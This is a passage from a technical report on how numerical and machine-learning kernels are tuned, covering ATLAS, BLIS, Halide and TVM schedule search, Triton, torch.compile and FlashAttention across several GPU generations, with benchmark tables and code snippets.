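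GotoBLAS organizes the work differently from ATLAS. It copies a large block of A into contiguous memory so that the block stays in the level-2 cache, and it moves narrow strips of B through the smaller level-1 cache. A hand-written inner kernel does the arithmetic. BLIS, a framework from the University of Texas at Austin, uses the same approach but makes the hand-written part smaller. Van Zee and van de Geijn explain in *BLIS* that nearly all the computation in the matrix routines can be expressed with a few very simple kernels. For matrix multiplication, a programmer writes one small kernel for each type of processor and sets the block sizes, while portable C code supplies the five loops around the kernel.

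Low, Igual and colleagues give an example for one core of an Intel Xeon in *Analytical Modeling is Enough for High Performance BLIS*. The best block of A had 96 rows and 256 columns, or 192 KB of 8-byte numbers, which fits in the chip's 256 KB level-2 cache. A strip of B four columns wide would take up 8 KB of the level-1 cache. ATLAS's largest block, 80×80, occupies only 50 KB.

Low and colleagues argue that Yotov and colleagues' test did not settle whether the fastest libraries need a search, because it modelled an algorithm that was already slower than Goto's. The test also compared two kinds of generated code, neither of which could usually compete with hand-written kernels. Low and colleagues' own formula accounts for vector registers and several levels of cache. They report that the settings it chose for BLIS performed about as well as those experts had tuned manually.

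This evidence goes further than the 2005 test because the baseline is among the best available code. But it covers only one core and 8-byte numbers, and a person still has to write the inner kernel. With the formula, developers can calculate the settings before they have access to a new chip, whereas ATLAS needs the chip to run its search.

### How ATLAS's gains ran out

The IBM Power 3 is the clearest case of code running close to the hardware's limit. Code tuned by search, code tuned by formula, contributed kernels and IBM's own library all performed almost identically on it. ATLAS reached 1,264 million operations per second, 84% of the chip's peak of 1,500 million, so even perfect code could have been at most 19% faster.

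The Pentium 4 is an example of search saturation. With the older floating-point instructions, the 2 GHz chip could do at most about one operation per cycle, or 2,000 million per second. The generated kernel reached 1,504 million, or 75% of that limit. SSE2 instructions doubled the chip's peak to 4,000 million, and the hand-written kernel that used them reached 83% of that peak. More trials would not have closed the gap, because the search space did not include SSE2 instructions.

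ATLAS could avoid generational saturation when caches grew or more registers became available, because it adapted to those changes automatically. Whaley and colleagues describe how the first version of GCC for Sun's UltraSPARC let C programs use only 16 of the chip's 32 floating-point registers. ATLAS tuned its kernel for 16, and once GCC could use all 32, rerunning the search produced faster code. But when new kinds of instructions reopened the performance gap, people had to close it by writing kernels or extending the generator.

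ATLAS was therefore much faster than plain compiled loops, and it offered the same gain on each new processor because compilers still handled those loops badly. As with the retuned attention kernel, these gains did not compound, because each one only let users get the full benefit of faster hardware.

### Why experts and vendors took over

Low and colleagues say that a hand-coded library such as BLIS or OpenBLAS is almost always faster than one that ATLAS generates, even when ATLAS starts with a hand-written inner kernel. Once the kernel is written by hand, the search saves little work, because only a few settings remain and an expert or a formula can choose them.

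The market also changed in the experts' favour. In 1998, Whaley and Dongarra had to support many different processor designs from DEC, HP, IBM, Intel, SGI and Sun. Most servers and personal computers now use x86 or Arm processors, so one specialist's kernel can run on a very large number of machines. Chip vendors have a further reason to pay for this work, because a fast library makes their hardware look better. They can also begin tuning before a chip goes on sale.

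In 2025–2026, the main choices are vendor libraries and open-source libraries with hand-written kernels. Intel supplies oneMKL, Apple supplies Accelerate, and AMD's library for its processors builds on BLIS. Nvidia supplies cuBLAS for GPUs. OpenBLAS comes with the Julia language and with the ready-made Linux and Windows packages of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. MATLAB, which Yelick and colleagues list as an early adopter of ATLAS, now uses Intel's library on Intel processors. ATLAS's last stable release dates from 2016. FFTW remains in wide use and can still time alternative plans on the user's machine.

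A program that calls several library routines in sequence can run slower than necessary even if each routine is perfectly tuned. Suppose a program multiplies a 4,000×4,000 matrix by one vector and the matrix's transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) by another. The matrix occupies 128 MB, and two separate calls read it twice. A single loop could do both calculations while reading it once, which would make this memory-bound work up to twice as fast.

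The Build to Order BLAS, a specialized compiler for matrix algebra, searches for such combinations. *Reliable Generation of High-Performance* (2012), which presents the compiler, reports that ordinary optimizing compilers often reached only a quarter of the speed of hand-optimized code on these sequences. A vendor cannot prepare a tuned routine for every sequence a programmer might write, so automatic search can still optimize sequences that experts have not already tuned.

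## Halide and TVM: searching over schedules

Photo editing and neural networks involve long sequences of simple steps, which libraries of separately tuned routines handle poorly. Halide, a programming language for image processing, and TVM, a compiler for neural networks, separate what a program computes from its schedule, which is the order, grouping and placement of the steps. Software can then try thousands of schedules for one computation and keep the fastest. In *Scheduling Languages* (2024), Hall, Oancea and colleagues cite several systems from 2006 onwards that let expert programmers specify schedules, and credit Halide with popularizing the idea.

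### One blur and five schedules

A 3×3 blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. Averaging horizontally and then averaging the results vertically gives the same picture, apart from rounding, with four additions per pixel instead of eight. In Halide the two stages look roughly like this:

```
blurx(x, y) = (in(x-1, y) + in(x, y) + in(x+1, y)) / 3
out(x, y)   = (blurx(x, y-1) + blurx(x, y) + blurx(x, y+1)) / 3
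```

These lines don't specify when to compute each value of `blurx` or where to store it. *Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Barnes and colleagues, 2013) works through the options for an image 3,072 pixels wide and 2,048 high.

The obvious program finishes the first stage for the whole image before starting the second. It repeats no work, but it has to store 6.3 million intermediate values and fetch them again much later. At the other extreme, the program can inline the first stage, computing the three `blurx` values each output pixel needs just before using them. It then stores almost nothing, but it computes each value three times because three output pixels use it.

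Keeping only the last three rows of `blurx` in a sliding window avoids both problems, but the program has to work through the rows in order, so different cores can't take different parts of the image. As a compromise, the program can divide the output into 32×32 tiles and run both stages on one tile at a time. Each tile needs 34 rows of `blurx`, its own 32 plus one above and one below, so the program computes about 6% more first-stage rows than necessary.

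| Schedule | First-stage work | Total additions | Values of `blurx` stored | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage by stage | 1× | 1× | 6.3 million | Everything within a stage |
| Inlined | 3× | 2× | 3 per pixel in progress | All pixels |
| Sliding window | 1× | 1× | 9,216 | Pixels within a row |
| 32×32 tiles | 1.06× | 1.03× | 1,088 per tile in progress | All tiles |
| Sliding window in 8-row strips | 1.25× | 1.13× | 9,216 per strip in progress | All strips |

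(Ragan-Kelley and colleagues list 1.0625× and 1.25× as the total work for the last two schedules, but those ratios apply only to the first stage.)

The tiled version ran ten times as fast as the stage-by-stage version when both used cores and vector instructions in the same way. The strip version was 10% faster than the tiled version on one machine and 10% slower on another, so even for this tiny program the best schedule depends on the hardware.

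A programmer can write a tiled schedule in two lines:

```
out.tile(x, y, xi, yi, 256, 32).vectorize(xi, 8).parallel(y);
blurx.compute_at(out, x).vectorize(x, 8);
```

The first line divides the output into tiles 256 pixels wide and 32 high, processes eight pixels per vector instruction and spreads the rows of tiles over the cores. The second computes `blurx` separately for each tile. A later article also called *Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that a schedule like this took 0.29 milliseconds per megapixel on an Intel Core i7-4790, compared with 6.5 for plain C++ and 0.30 for hand-tuned C++.

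Changing a Halide schedule does not change the output. Adams (2025), in *Decoupling Performance and Correctness with User-Schedulable Languages*, calls this the core guarantee. A C compiler has to prove that reordering a loop is safe, and often it cannot. Halide avoids the problem by restricting the programs people can write. For example, the limits of a loop can't depend on values computed inside it.

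### Timing thousands of schedules

Ragan-Kelley and colleagues built an autotuner for Halide in 2013. They estimated that their largest test program, a photo filter with 99 stages, has at least 10⁷²⁰ possible schedules, so the autotuner uses a genetic algorithm. It compiles and times 128 schedules, then forms the next 128 by copying the best, combining parts of good ones, making random changes and adding new random schedules. Tuning took between two hours and two days. In every case, the autotuner found a schedule within 15% of the final one's speed in less than a day.

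They compared the results on a four-core Intel Xeon with the best published expert code they could find:

| Program | Stages | Expert code (ms) | Tuned Halide (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2 | 13 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Bilateral grid | 7 | 158 | 36 | 4.4 |
| Camera pipeline | 32 | 49 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Multi-scale interpolation | 49 | 54 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Local Laplacian filter | 99 | 189 | 113 | 1.7 |

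The geometric mean speedup is 2.2×, equal to about 20 years of compiler progress at Proebsting's rate. The expert version of the bilateral grid was a weak baseline because it used only one core. Without it, the mean is 1.85×. The local Laplacian filter had a stronger baseline, which Adobe's developers had spent two to three weeks optimizing. The Halide version took one day to write.

On an Nvidia GPU, the tuned bilateral grid ran 2.3 times as fast as code its inventors had written by hand. The autotuned schedule used less parallelism in one step to reduce the time threads spent coordinating, a trade-off the original author found counterintuitive.

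Ragan-Kelley and colleagues attribute these gains to the number of options the autotuner could test. Trying another strategy in C can mean rewriting hundreds of lines, whereas in Halide it means changing the schedule. This also helps programmers who write schedules by hand, so part of the 2.2× gain is due to the language.

The autotuner could get stuck and need a restart, and complex programs needed hand-written rules about which changes to try. A schedule tuned for one image size could also be slow on another. When the researchers tuned the blur for a 30-megapixel image and ran it on a 0.3-megapixel one, it took 16 times as long as a schedule tuned for the small image. In the other direction, the slowdown was only a factor of 1.2.

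### Replacing timings with predictions

In *Automatically Scheduling Halide Image Processing Pipelines*, Mullapudi, Adams and colleagues (2016) described a scheduler that chooses schedules without running trials. It applies a standard pattern of tiling wherever a simple cost formula predicts a benefit, and it finishes in seconds. They reported that its schedules were competitive with, and often better than, those of expert Halide developers on server processors, mobile processors and GPUs.

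The 2016 scheduler did less well in a later test. Adams, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs*, found that expert schedules were on average 70% faster than the scheduler's. They used a newer processor and a partly different set of programs. They say that hand-designed cost formulas can be adjusted to do well on a few applications but then struggle on others, which would explain why the earlier results did not hold up.

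Their own scheduler uses beam search. It works backwards from the program's last stage, deciding for each stage where to compute and store it and how to divide it into tiles. At each step it extends 32 partial schedules in many ways, ranks the results with a cost model and keeps the best 32. It makes five passes, fixing the broad structure before the details. A faster, greedy mode keeps only one partial schedule and makes one pass.

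The cost model combines 27 hand-designed quantities, such as the number of times the program allocates memory. A small neural network predicts how much each one should count toward the running time, and the weighted sum is the predicted running time. To train the network, the researchers generated random programs and timed them, in five rounds of 10,000 programs with 32 schedules each. These timings, about 1.6 million in total, only have to be done once for each type of processor.

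Predicting a schedule's running time is much faster than measuring it. For a program called lens blur, the search considered 1.47 million schedules in 166 seconds. Compiling and running them all, at two seconds each, would have taken 34 days.

The scheduler can also use real timings if the user is willing to wait. The table gives average speeds on an Intel Core i9-7960X for 16 programs (15 for the experts, who wrote no schedule for the neural network ResNet-50):

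| Scheduler | Search time | Speed relative to the 2016 scheduler | Speed relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 rules | Seconds | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 2019, greedy | Up to 1.6 seconds | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 2019, beam search | Up to 166 seconds | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| 2019, timing 32 candidates | About 10 minutes | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 2019, repeated timing and retraining | 3 hours | 2.35 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | | 1.70 | 1.00 |

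Beam search's 75% gain over the old scheduler in three years gives a doubling time of 3.7 years, but its gain over expert schedules was 3%. The three-hour search has a more convincing lead over the experts of 38%, although one poor expert schedule inflates it. Without that program, the experts' average rises from 1.70 to 2.10, and the lead would fall to about 12% if the search's own average stayed the same.

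Adams and colleagues ran two further tests to see where the gains came from. When they restricted beam search to the kinds of schedule that the 2016 scheduler could consider, the gain dropped from 75% to 28%. The old scheduler was therefore limited more by its search space than by how well it searched that space. They also ran beam search with the cost model that had been retrained for three hours. The resulting code was 82% faster than the 2016 scheduler's, only slightly better than the 75% with the original model, so most of the benefit of the long search came from timing more candidates.

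### TVM's templates

TVM applies Halide's separation to neural networks, which spend most of their time on operations such as matrix multiplication and convolution (sliding a small grid of weights over an image). *TVM* (2018) describes a system that optimizes whole networks for many kinds of hardware. The alternative was hand-tuned libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) explains that such libraries supported only a narrow range of server GPUs and that every new chip or operation needed more manual work.

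The autotuner AutoTVM was the first search framework in TVM, according to *TLP* (2022). For each operation, a person writes a template that describes the general structure of the code, and AutoTVM fills in the choices the template leaves open, such as tile sizes, loop order and what to keep in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

Even a simple template allows many versions of a program. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes three nested loops of 1,024 passes each. The template might split each of the two loops over the result into four, to divide the work among the levels of a GPU. There are 286 ways to write 1,024 as an ordered product of four whole numbers, so the two loops have 286² = 81,796 combinations. The third loop can be split in two in 11 ways, which brings the total to about 900,000. Convolutions have more loops, and Chen and colleagues put the number of versions for a single GPU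 operation in the billions.

### One round of tuning

AutoTVM repeats the same steps until it has used up its allowance of trials:

1. It proposes candidates by simulated annealing. Starting from existing schedules, it makes random changes and keeps those that the cost model predicts will be faster. It also accepts some that the model predicts will be slower, so that it doesn't get stuck.
2. It selects a batch from the best predictions, with some preference for variety, and adds a few schedules at random (5% of the batch, for example). The random ones guard against blind spots in the cost model.
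3. It compiles each schedule in the batch and times it on the actual chip, which takes a few seconds per schedule.
4. It adds the timings to its records and retrains the cost model on all of them.

AutoTVM returns the fastest schedule it has timed, so a wrong prediction wastes trials but never replaces a faster schedule with a slower one.

The main version of the cost model uses decision trees. Its inputs describe each loop, including how often the code accesses memory and how much data it reuses. The model only has to put schedules in the right order, so Chen and colleagues train it on pairs. If schedules i and j took times cᵢ and cⱼ, and the model gives them scores f(i) and f(j), the penalty for the pair is

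log(1 + exp(−sign(cᵢ − cⱼ) × (f(i) − f(j)))).

Suppose two schedules take 2 and 3 milliseconds. A model that predicts 20 and 30 is far off on the times but picks the faster schedule, and its penalty is only 0.00005. A model that predicts 2.6 and 2.4 is much closer but picks the slower one, and its penalty is 0.8. In tests, training with this penalty usually worked slightly better than training on the times themselves. The preference for variety made no difference for most operations.

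### Speed against trials

Chen and colleagues plotted speed against the number of trials for convolutions from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on an Nvidia TITAN X. With either of two cost models, AutoTVM found code that ran about twice as fast as the code found by random search. It also improved faster than a genetic algorithm, even when the genetic algorithm could time twice as many schedules.

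Curves of this kind usually rise steeply and then flatten, and random search shows why. On average, it takes about 100 random trials to find a schedule among the best 1%, about 1,000 to find one among the best 0.1%, and about 10,000 for the best 0.01%. Each step takes ten times as many trials as the last, whether or not the code is near the hardware ceiling. In this test, random search had the same search space and chip as the other method, so the better search method was enough to double the code's speed.

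A cost model reduces the number of trials because it can reject thousands of poor candidates without timing them. It can also reuse what it learned from other operations. Chen and colleagues report that this made tuning 2 to 10 times faster.

"Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs", the AutoTVM paper, reports speedups of 1.2× to 3.8× over existing frameworks for whole networks, and describes its results as competitive with hand-tuned libraries on low-power processors, mobile GPUs and server GPUs. The 2× speedup is relative to random search and the 3.8× is relative to a framework, so neither means that AutoTVM's convolutions were that much faster than a vendor's best kernel.

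### Search spaces that people did not write out

AutoTVM could find only schedules that its template allowed. Ansor, which TVM's developers added in 2020, removed the templates. It applies general rules to a computation to derive possible code structures, fills in the details at random, and improves the results with an evolutionary search and a learned cost model. It also divides its trials among the parts of a network, giving more to those where further tuning is likely to save the most time. Its developers reported speedups over the best existing alternatives of up to 3.8× on an Intel processor, 2.6× on an ARM processor and 1.7× on an Nvidia GPU.

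General rules also have limits. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's V100 GPU (2017) has a peak of about 125 trillion operations per second with its matrix units, which multiply small matrices in one instruction, and about 31 trillion without them. Ansor left the choice of instructions to conventional compilers, which did not turn its loops into matrix instructions, so its search could reach at most a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak, however many trials it ran. ATLAS had the same problem with the Pentium 4's vector instructions. The TITAN X in the AutoTVM tests had no matrix units, so this gap did not affect those results.

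AutoTVM's templates could use such hardware if a person added the instruction. One of Chen and colleagues' examples divides a matrix multiplication into 8×8 blocks and computes each block with a special instruction. MetaSchedule, the next TVM framework, lets people add such knowledge to a generated search space. *Tensor Program Optimization with Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes this search space as a program that makes random choices, parts of which specialists can write themselves. A specialist could, for example, add a rule that fits part of a computation to a matrix unit and leave the tile sizes to the search. MetaSchedule's performance was competitive with the leading frameworks', so its main contribution was making the search space easier to extend.

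### Where the gains stopped

Some of this code has little room left for improvement. The Halide blur reads two bytes and writes two bytes per pixel, or 4 MB per megapixel. If the image is too large for the cache, a program that takes 0.29 milliseconds per megapixel moves about 14 billion bytes per second. The i7-4790's memory can deliver 25.6 billion. Processors also often fetch a block of memory before overwriting it, which would raise the traffic to about 21 billion bytes per second, or 81% of the limit. Better code could therefore be at most 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, depending on whether the processor does this. The hand-tuned C++ ran at almost the same speed, which also suggests that the blur was close to the memory limit.

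More often, the search fell short because faster code lay outside the search space, as with the 2016 Halide scheduler and Ansor on matrix units. The 2019 Halide scheduler's search space also has gaps. For instance, it doesn't include splitting one long sum into parts that run in parallel, although Halide can do this.

Autotuners also had to compete with vendors' libraries on popular operations, and those libraries kept improving. Adams and colleagues' version of ResNet-50 was faster than TensorFlow and PyTorch but slower than MXNet, all three of which used Intel's neural-network library. Vendors have since automated part of what gave TVM its advantage. For example, Nvidia's cuDNN can now generate at run time some kernels that combine several operations. Autotuners have the most to offer where vendors have little reason to invest, such as on unusual operations or less common chips.

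Tuning time also limits where schedule search is practical. ResNet-18 contains 12 different shapes of convolution, and each needs its own search. At 1,000 trials per shape and three seconds per trial, tuning takes ten hours for one type of chip. The search may have to be repeated if the image size changes, which alters the shapes, or if the chip changes, which alters the timings. The problem is worse for language models, because text length varies between requests. *TLP* notes that few studies have looked at cost models that work across different hardware. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict how scheduling decisions change a program, and reports substantially more efficient tuning in TVM.

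New hardware kept reopening performance gaps, so these systems did not reach generational saturation. The work needed to close the gaps depended on what had changed. Rerunning the search was often enough for a chip with a larger cache or more cores. For a different kind of processor, the 2019 Halide scheduler needed new training data. When Adams and colleagues used their Intel-trained cost model on an ARM processor, beam search was only 23% faster than the 2016 scheduler, compared with 75% on the Intel chip. GPUs also required changes to the search space. Adams and colleagues say that adding a new architecture is not trivial, because someone has to check whether the cost model captures what affects performance on it.

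### Halide and TVM in 2025–2026

Halide is still used for image processing, including at Adobe, where Adams works on Halide and Photoshop. By 2018, programmers had used it in code for tens of thousands of servers and hundreds of millions of phones. Qualcomm documents how to use the 2019 autoscheduler with its Halide tools. Digne, in a replicability review of *Automatically Scheduling Halide Image Processing Pipelines*, quotes a notice on the project's website that the 2019 method has superseded the 2016 one, although Halide still includes the older scheduler.

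Automatic scheduling has not replaced experts. Adams describes teams in which many engineers write algorithms and a few performance specialists help with the schedules. In his view, languages like Halide make these specialists more productive but do not reduce the expertise they need.

TVM has grown into a complete system for deploying neural networks, and Adams now calls its scheduling language "almost an internal implementation detail". MLC LLM, an open-source project, uses TVM to compile language models for phones, web browsers and GPUs from several vendors. TVM's developers designed it for this kind of work, because no single vendor's library covers all those devices. On Nvidia's newest GPUs, much custom kernel work has moved to languages such as Triton, in which people write the code for each tile themselves and leave fewer decisions to a search.

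## Triton and the gap that each new GPU reopens

Triton is a programming language for GPU kernels that relies much less on search than TVM does. The programmer writes code for one tile, a small rectangular block of data, and the compiler decides how the GPU's threads execute it. Tillet, Kung and Cox (*Triton*, 2019) wanted an alternative to Nvidia's libraries, which covered only a limited set of operations, so experts had to write anything new. Halide and TVM could handle more operations, but according to Triton's documentation they are markedly slower than the best handwritten kernels.

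### A matrix multiplication, tile by tile

In CUDA, Nvidia's own system for GPU programming, people usually write the code for a single thread, and thousands of threads run it at once. They also have to choose what to keep in shared memory, a small, fast memory on the chip, and make threads wait for one another at the right moments. A Triton program doesn't mention threads at all. In simplified form, a matrix multiplication looks like this:

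```
acc = zeros(128, 128)
for k in range(0, K, 64):
    a = load(A, 128 rows, 64 columns from k)
    b = load(B, 64 rows from k, 128 columns)
    acc = acc + dot(a, b)
store(C, acc)
```

Each run of this program computes one 128×128 tile of the result. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes 1,024 runs, and each run goes through the loop 64 times. The GPU carries out many runs at once.

The compiler fills in the details that a CUDA programmer would write by hand:

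- It arranges the threads so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, because the GPU fetches memory in large blocks.
- It works out how long the program needs each tile and reserves shared memory for that time.
- It adds barriers wherever one thread could otherwise read data before another has written it.
- It starts loading the next tiles before the arithmetic on the current ones has finished.

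The best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. A 128×128 tile does 64 multiply-adds for every number it loads, while a 64×64 tile does 32. But a 512×512 result contains only 16 of the larger tiles, so most of the 148 processors on Nvidia's B200 GPU would be idle. The programmer therefore lists a few sizes, and Triton's autotuner times them and keeps the fastest. The matrix multiplication that Tillet and colleagues published lists four heights, four widths and two depths, which make 32 combinations. AutoTVM's templates can allow billions of versions of a single operation.

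Programmers must write more code to get this smaller search space. A matrix multiplication can be defined in one line in TVM, while Tillet and colleagues' Triton version takes about 30 lines.

### Speed against Nvidia's libraries

Tillet and colleagues tested Triton on a GTX 1070, a consumer GPU from 2016. Triton's matrix multiplication was generally about as fast as cuBLAS, and both exceeded 90% of the chip's peak on some tasks. The other compilers they tested were two to three times slower than Triton, except that TVM was less than twice as slow when matrix sizes were multiples of 32.

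cuBLAS remained faster on some products with few rows and columns but long sums. It split each sum into parts that ran in parallel, which kept more of the chip busy. Triton also beat one of the convolution methods in Nvidia's cuDNN library. This was a weaker baseline, because cuDNN had faster methods for the same convolutions and, as Tillet and colleagues suggest, Nvidia may have put little effort into the slower one.

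The GTX 1070 has no matrix units, and Triton did not yet support them. OpenAI's *Introducing Triton* (2021) announced version 1.0, with a syntax close to Python's. OpenAI claimed that fewer than 25 lines of Triton could match cuBLAS at multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. Matching cuBLAS shows that a programmer could reach the speed of the best existing code with far less work, though it gives no speedup over that code. The same methods apply to operations that no library offers. For example, Tillet and colleagues combined a convolution with a step that shifts its input, and the shift added almost no running time.

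### Triton inside PyTorch

PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. In 2023 its developers released torch.compile, which collects operations, combines them where possible and generates Triton code for the GPU. People can therefore use Triton without learning to write it.

In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested torch.compile on more than 180 models with an A100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU from 2020. The geometric mean speedup over ordinary PyTorch was 2.27× for running models and 1.41× for training them.

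Most of the benefit comes from combining operations. PyTorch can compute a base-2 logarithm as a natural logarithm followed by a multiplication by 1.4427. Running these steps as two kernels reads and writes the whole list of numbers twice, while a combined kernel does so once.

Ansel and colleagues measured the effect of individual optimizations by switching them off. These are the speedups over ordinary PyTorch on a set of language and other models from the Hugging Face library, with 16-bit numbers:

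| Version of torch.compile | Running models | Training models |
|---|---|---|
| All optimizations | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| Without Triton's matrix multiplication | 1.85 | 1.41 |
| Without combining operations | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last row somewhat exaggerates the benefit of combining operations, because torch.compile first breaks large operations into small ones and relies on recombining them. Triton's matrix multiplication adds only about 3%. Without it, torch.compile calls Nvidia's libraries, so on the A100 Triton was at best slightly ahead of those libraries at matrix multiplication.

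Ordinary PyTorch is a convenient baseline, but it isn't the best code available. The closest competing compiler achieved a 1.16× speedup on these models, and it could run only 33 of the 45. TVM's code was slower than ordinary PyTorch on all but four models in the GPU tests. But TVM may not have had time to find good schedules, because Ansel and colleagues limited each model to 30 minutes and tuning a network with TVM can take many hours.

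### Attention kernels on three generations of GPU

Attention is a good test of generational saturation because programmers have rewritten its kernel for three generations of Nvidia chips: the A100, the H100 of 2022 and the B200 of 2024. Tri Dao's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports 230 trillion operations per second on the A100, or 73% of peak. Shah and colleagues found that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak on the H100, and their FlashAttention-3 raised this to 75% (see the opening section). *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 71% on the B200.

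The table compares these results with those for Triton and cuDNN. The Triton and cuDNN 9.13 figures are estimates, calculated by dividing FlashAttention's best speed on the same chip by its reported speedup over the other kernel. FlashAttention-2 reaches 35% of the H100's peak speed.

| GPU | Attention kernel | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 230 | 73% |
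| A100 | Earlier FlashAttention in Triton | about 150–180 | about 49–56% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 | about 350 | 35% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | 740 | 75% |
| B200 | FlashAttention-3 | does not run | – |
| B200 | Triton | about 600–770 | about 26–34% |
| B200 | cuDNN 9.13 | about 1,240–1,470 | about 55–65% |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1,613 | 71% |
| B200 | cuDNN 9.19 | similar to FlashAttention-4 | similar |

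The H100's peak throughput is about three times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2 ran only 1.5 times as fast on it. FlashAttention-3 recovered the rest of the speedup, but it could not run on the B200, which does not support the H100's matrix instructions.

The best utilization was 73% on the A100 in 2023, 75% on the H100, and 71% on the B200 in 2026. The 2.1× gain on the H100 took a year, a doubling time of just under a year, but the gains did not compound from one GPU to the next.

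These results show no sign that the gains from optimizing attention level off with successive GPU generations. A gap of about 2.1× reopened on the H100, and on the B200 programmers had to replace the kernel altogether. The B200's gap is harder to measure because it depends on the baseline. FlashAttention-4 was 2.1–2.7 times as fast as Triton but only 1.1–1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, which Nvidia had already adapted to the chip.

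The kernels' own developers reported most of these speeds, which are best cases. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), which describes a competing kernel, provides a partial check. Its measurement of FlashAttention-4's peak was within 2% of the published figure.

Attention is also likely to have larger gaps than most kernels, because its exponentials can become a bottleneck when a new chip speeds up only its matrix multiplications.

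### What the new hardware required

Some of FlashAttention's gains did not require new hardware. For a text of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), standard attention writes out 67 million scores for each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer). The original *FlashAttention* (2022) processes the scores in tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. On an A100, it was generally 2–4 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better and, also on the A100, was 1.7–3.0 times as fast as the original.

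FlashAttention-4 combines changes for the B200 with improvements that would also help on other GPUs. The main hardware problem is that exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications. For one pair of 128×128 tiles, Zadouri and colleagues calculate that each takes 1,024 clock cycles. A kernel that does one after the other can't exceed 50% utilization, compared with 67% on the H100.

FlashAttention-4 therefore works on two tiles at once. While the matrix units multiply for one tile, other parts of the processor compute exponentials for the other. It also takes 10–25% of the exponentials away from the chip's special unit and calculates them with ordinary arithmetic. For this it splits the power into a whole number n and a fraction f:

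2ˣ = 2ⁿ × 2ᶠ.

Multiplying by 2ⁿ only changes the exponent field of a floating-point number, and a cubic polynomial approximates 2ᶠ. The polynomial's error is at most 0.009%, much smaller than the 0.39% error that rounding the result to 16 bits can introduce. If the kernel calculates a quarter of the exponentials this way, the special unit's time falls from 1,024 cycles to 768.

The value of this technique depends on the chip. Nvidia's later B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so the special unit would need only 512 cycles even without it.

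During training, attention also has a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. The bottleneck for this pass on the B200 is shared memory, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the matrix multiplications. Even with perfect overlap, the matrix-multiplication units can therefore be busy at most 77% of the time. The B200 lets two groups of threads work on one multiplication, with each loading only half of one input. FlashAttention-4 uses this to reduce the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, which raises the limit to 95%.

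Two other changes do not depend on the B200. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and normally rescales its earlier results whenever the maximum rises. FlashAttention-4 skips the small rescalings and corrects for them at the end. It also starts the longest pieces of work first, so that a few processors do not finish long after the others. This ordering sped up masked attention, in which each token uses only earlier ones, by 4–14% on the H200, a chip from the previous generation.

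FlashAttention-4's lead over other kernels is therefore partly algorithmic. The hardware-specific changes probably matter more for its 71% peak, because a kernel that didn't overlap its work could not get past 50%.

The competing kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 in the same test, reaching 1,787 trillion operations per second, or 79% of the GPU's peak. Part of the gain came from replacing the running maximum with a fixed value, another algorithmic change. For masked attention, however, its forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's.

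### Where Triton's automation falls short

Triton's original design suits a GPU on which the same threads fetch the data and do the arithmetic. The H100 added hardware that copies whole tiles in the background, and matrix instructions that run while the threads do other work. FlashAttention-3 uses both by giving different jobs to different warps, which are groups of 32 threads. *Sim-FA* (2026), which describes a simulator for such kernels, explains that some warps only fetch data while others compute. Overlapping more steps takes registers that larger tiles also need, so FlashAttention-3's developers timed the alternatives to choose a balance.

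The B200 made the division of labour more complicated by adding tensor memory, which holds the results of the matrix units. Each processor has 256 KB of it, and the program has to reserve space and move data in and out explicitly. *MpFA* (2026), which presents attention kernels for low-precision numbers, shows that two tiles of scores and two tiles of output, each 128 columns wide, fill all 512 columns. FlashAttention-4 saves space by overwriting the scores with the exponentials. It assigns two groups of 128 threads to the exponentials, one to rescaling, and one to running the matrix units and the copies.

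A Triton programmer writes only the loads, multiplications and exponentials. The compiler would have to infer from these that two tiles should alternate, and work out how many threads each job needs and which results can share memory. Timing more tile sizes does not help if every version has the same basic structure, because the faster code lies outside the search space. This is search saturation, as with ATLAS on the Pentium 4.

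Compiler developers can extend that space. Nvidia announced in early 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI to support Blackwell, the B200's generation of chips, in Triton. This spared Triton users from handling the new instructions themselves, but a year later attention written in Triton still ran at less than half the speed of FlashAttention-4.

*FlashNext-RL* (2026) shows what this means for a less common kernel. Its developers needed sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens, to train a language model. cuDNN's version was designed for a different arrangement of the data, and their Triton kernel was 1.34 to 1.58 times as fast. They then concentrated on part of the backward pass:

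| Version | Time for 64,000 tokens (ms) | Speedup over previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | 97 | – |
| Triton with the chip's background copies | 76.5 | 1.27 |
| Rewritten in CuTe DSL, a lower-level language | 46.7 | 1.64 |

Fetching the data takes about 41 milliseconds on its own and the matrix multiplication about 40, so even perfect overlap would make the last version only 1.14 times as fast. The two rewrites more than doubled the kernel's speed but sped up the whole training system by only 6.7%. Triton was good enough to beat an unsuitable library, and for most teams a further 6.7% might not justify rewriting the kernel.

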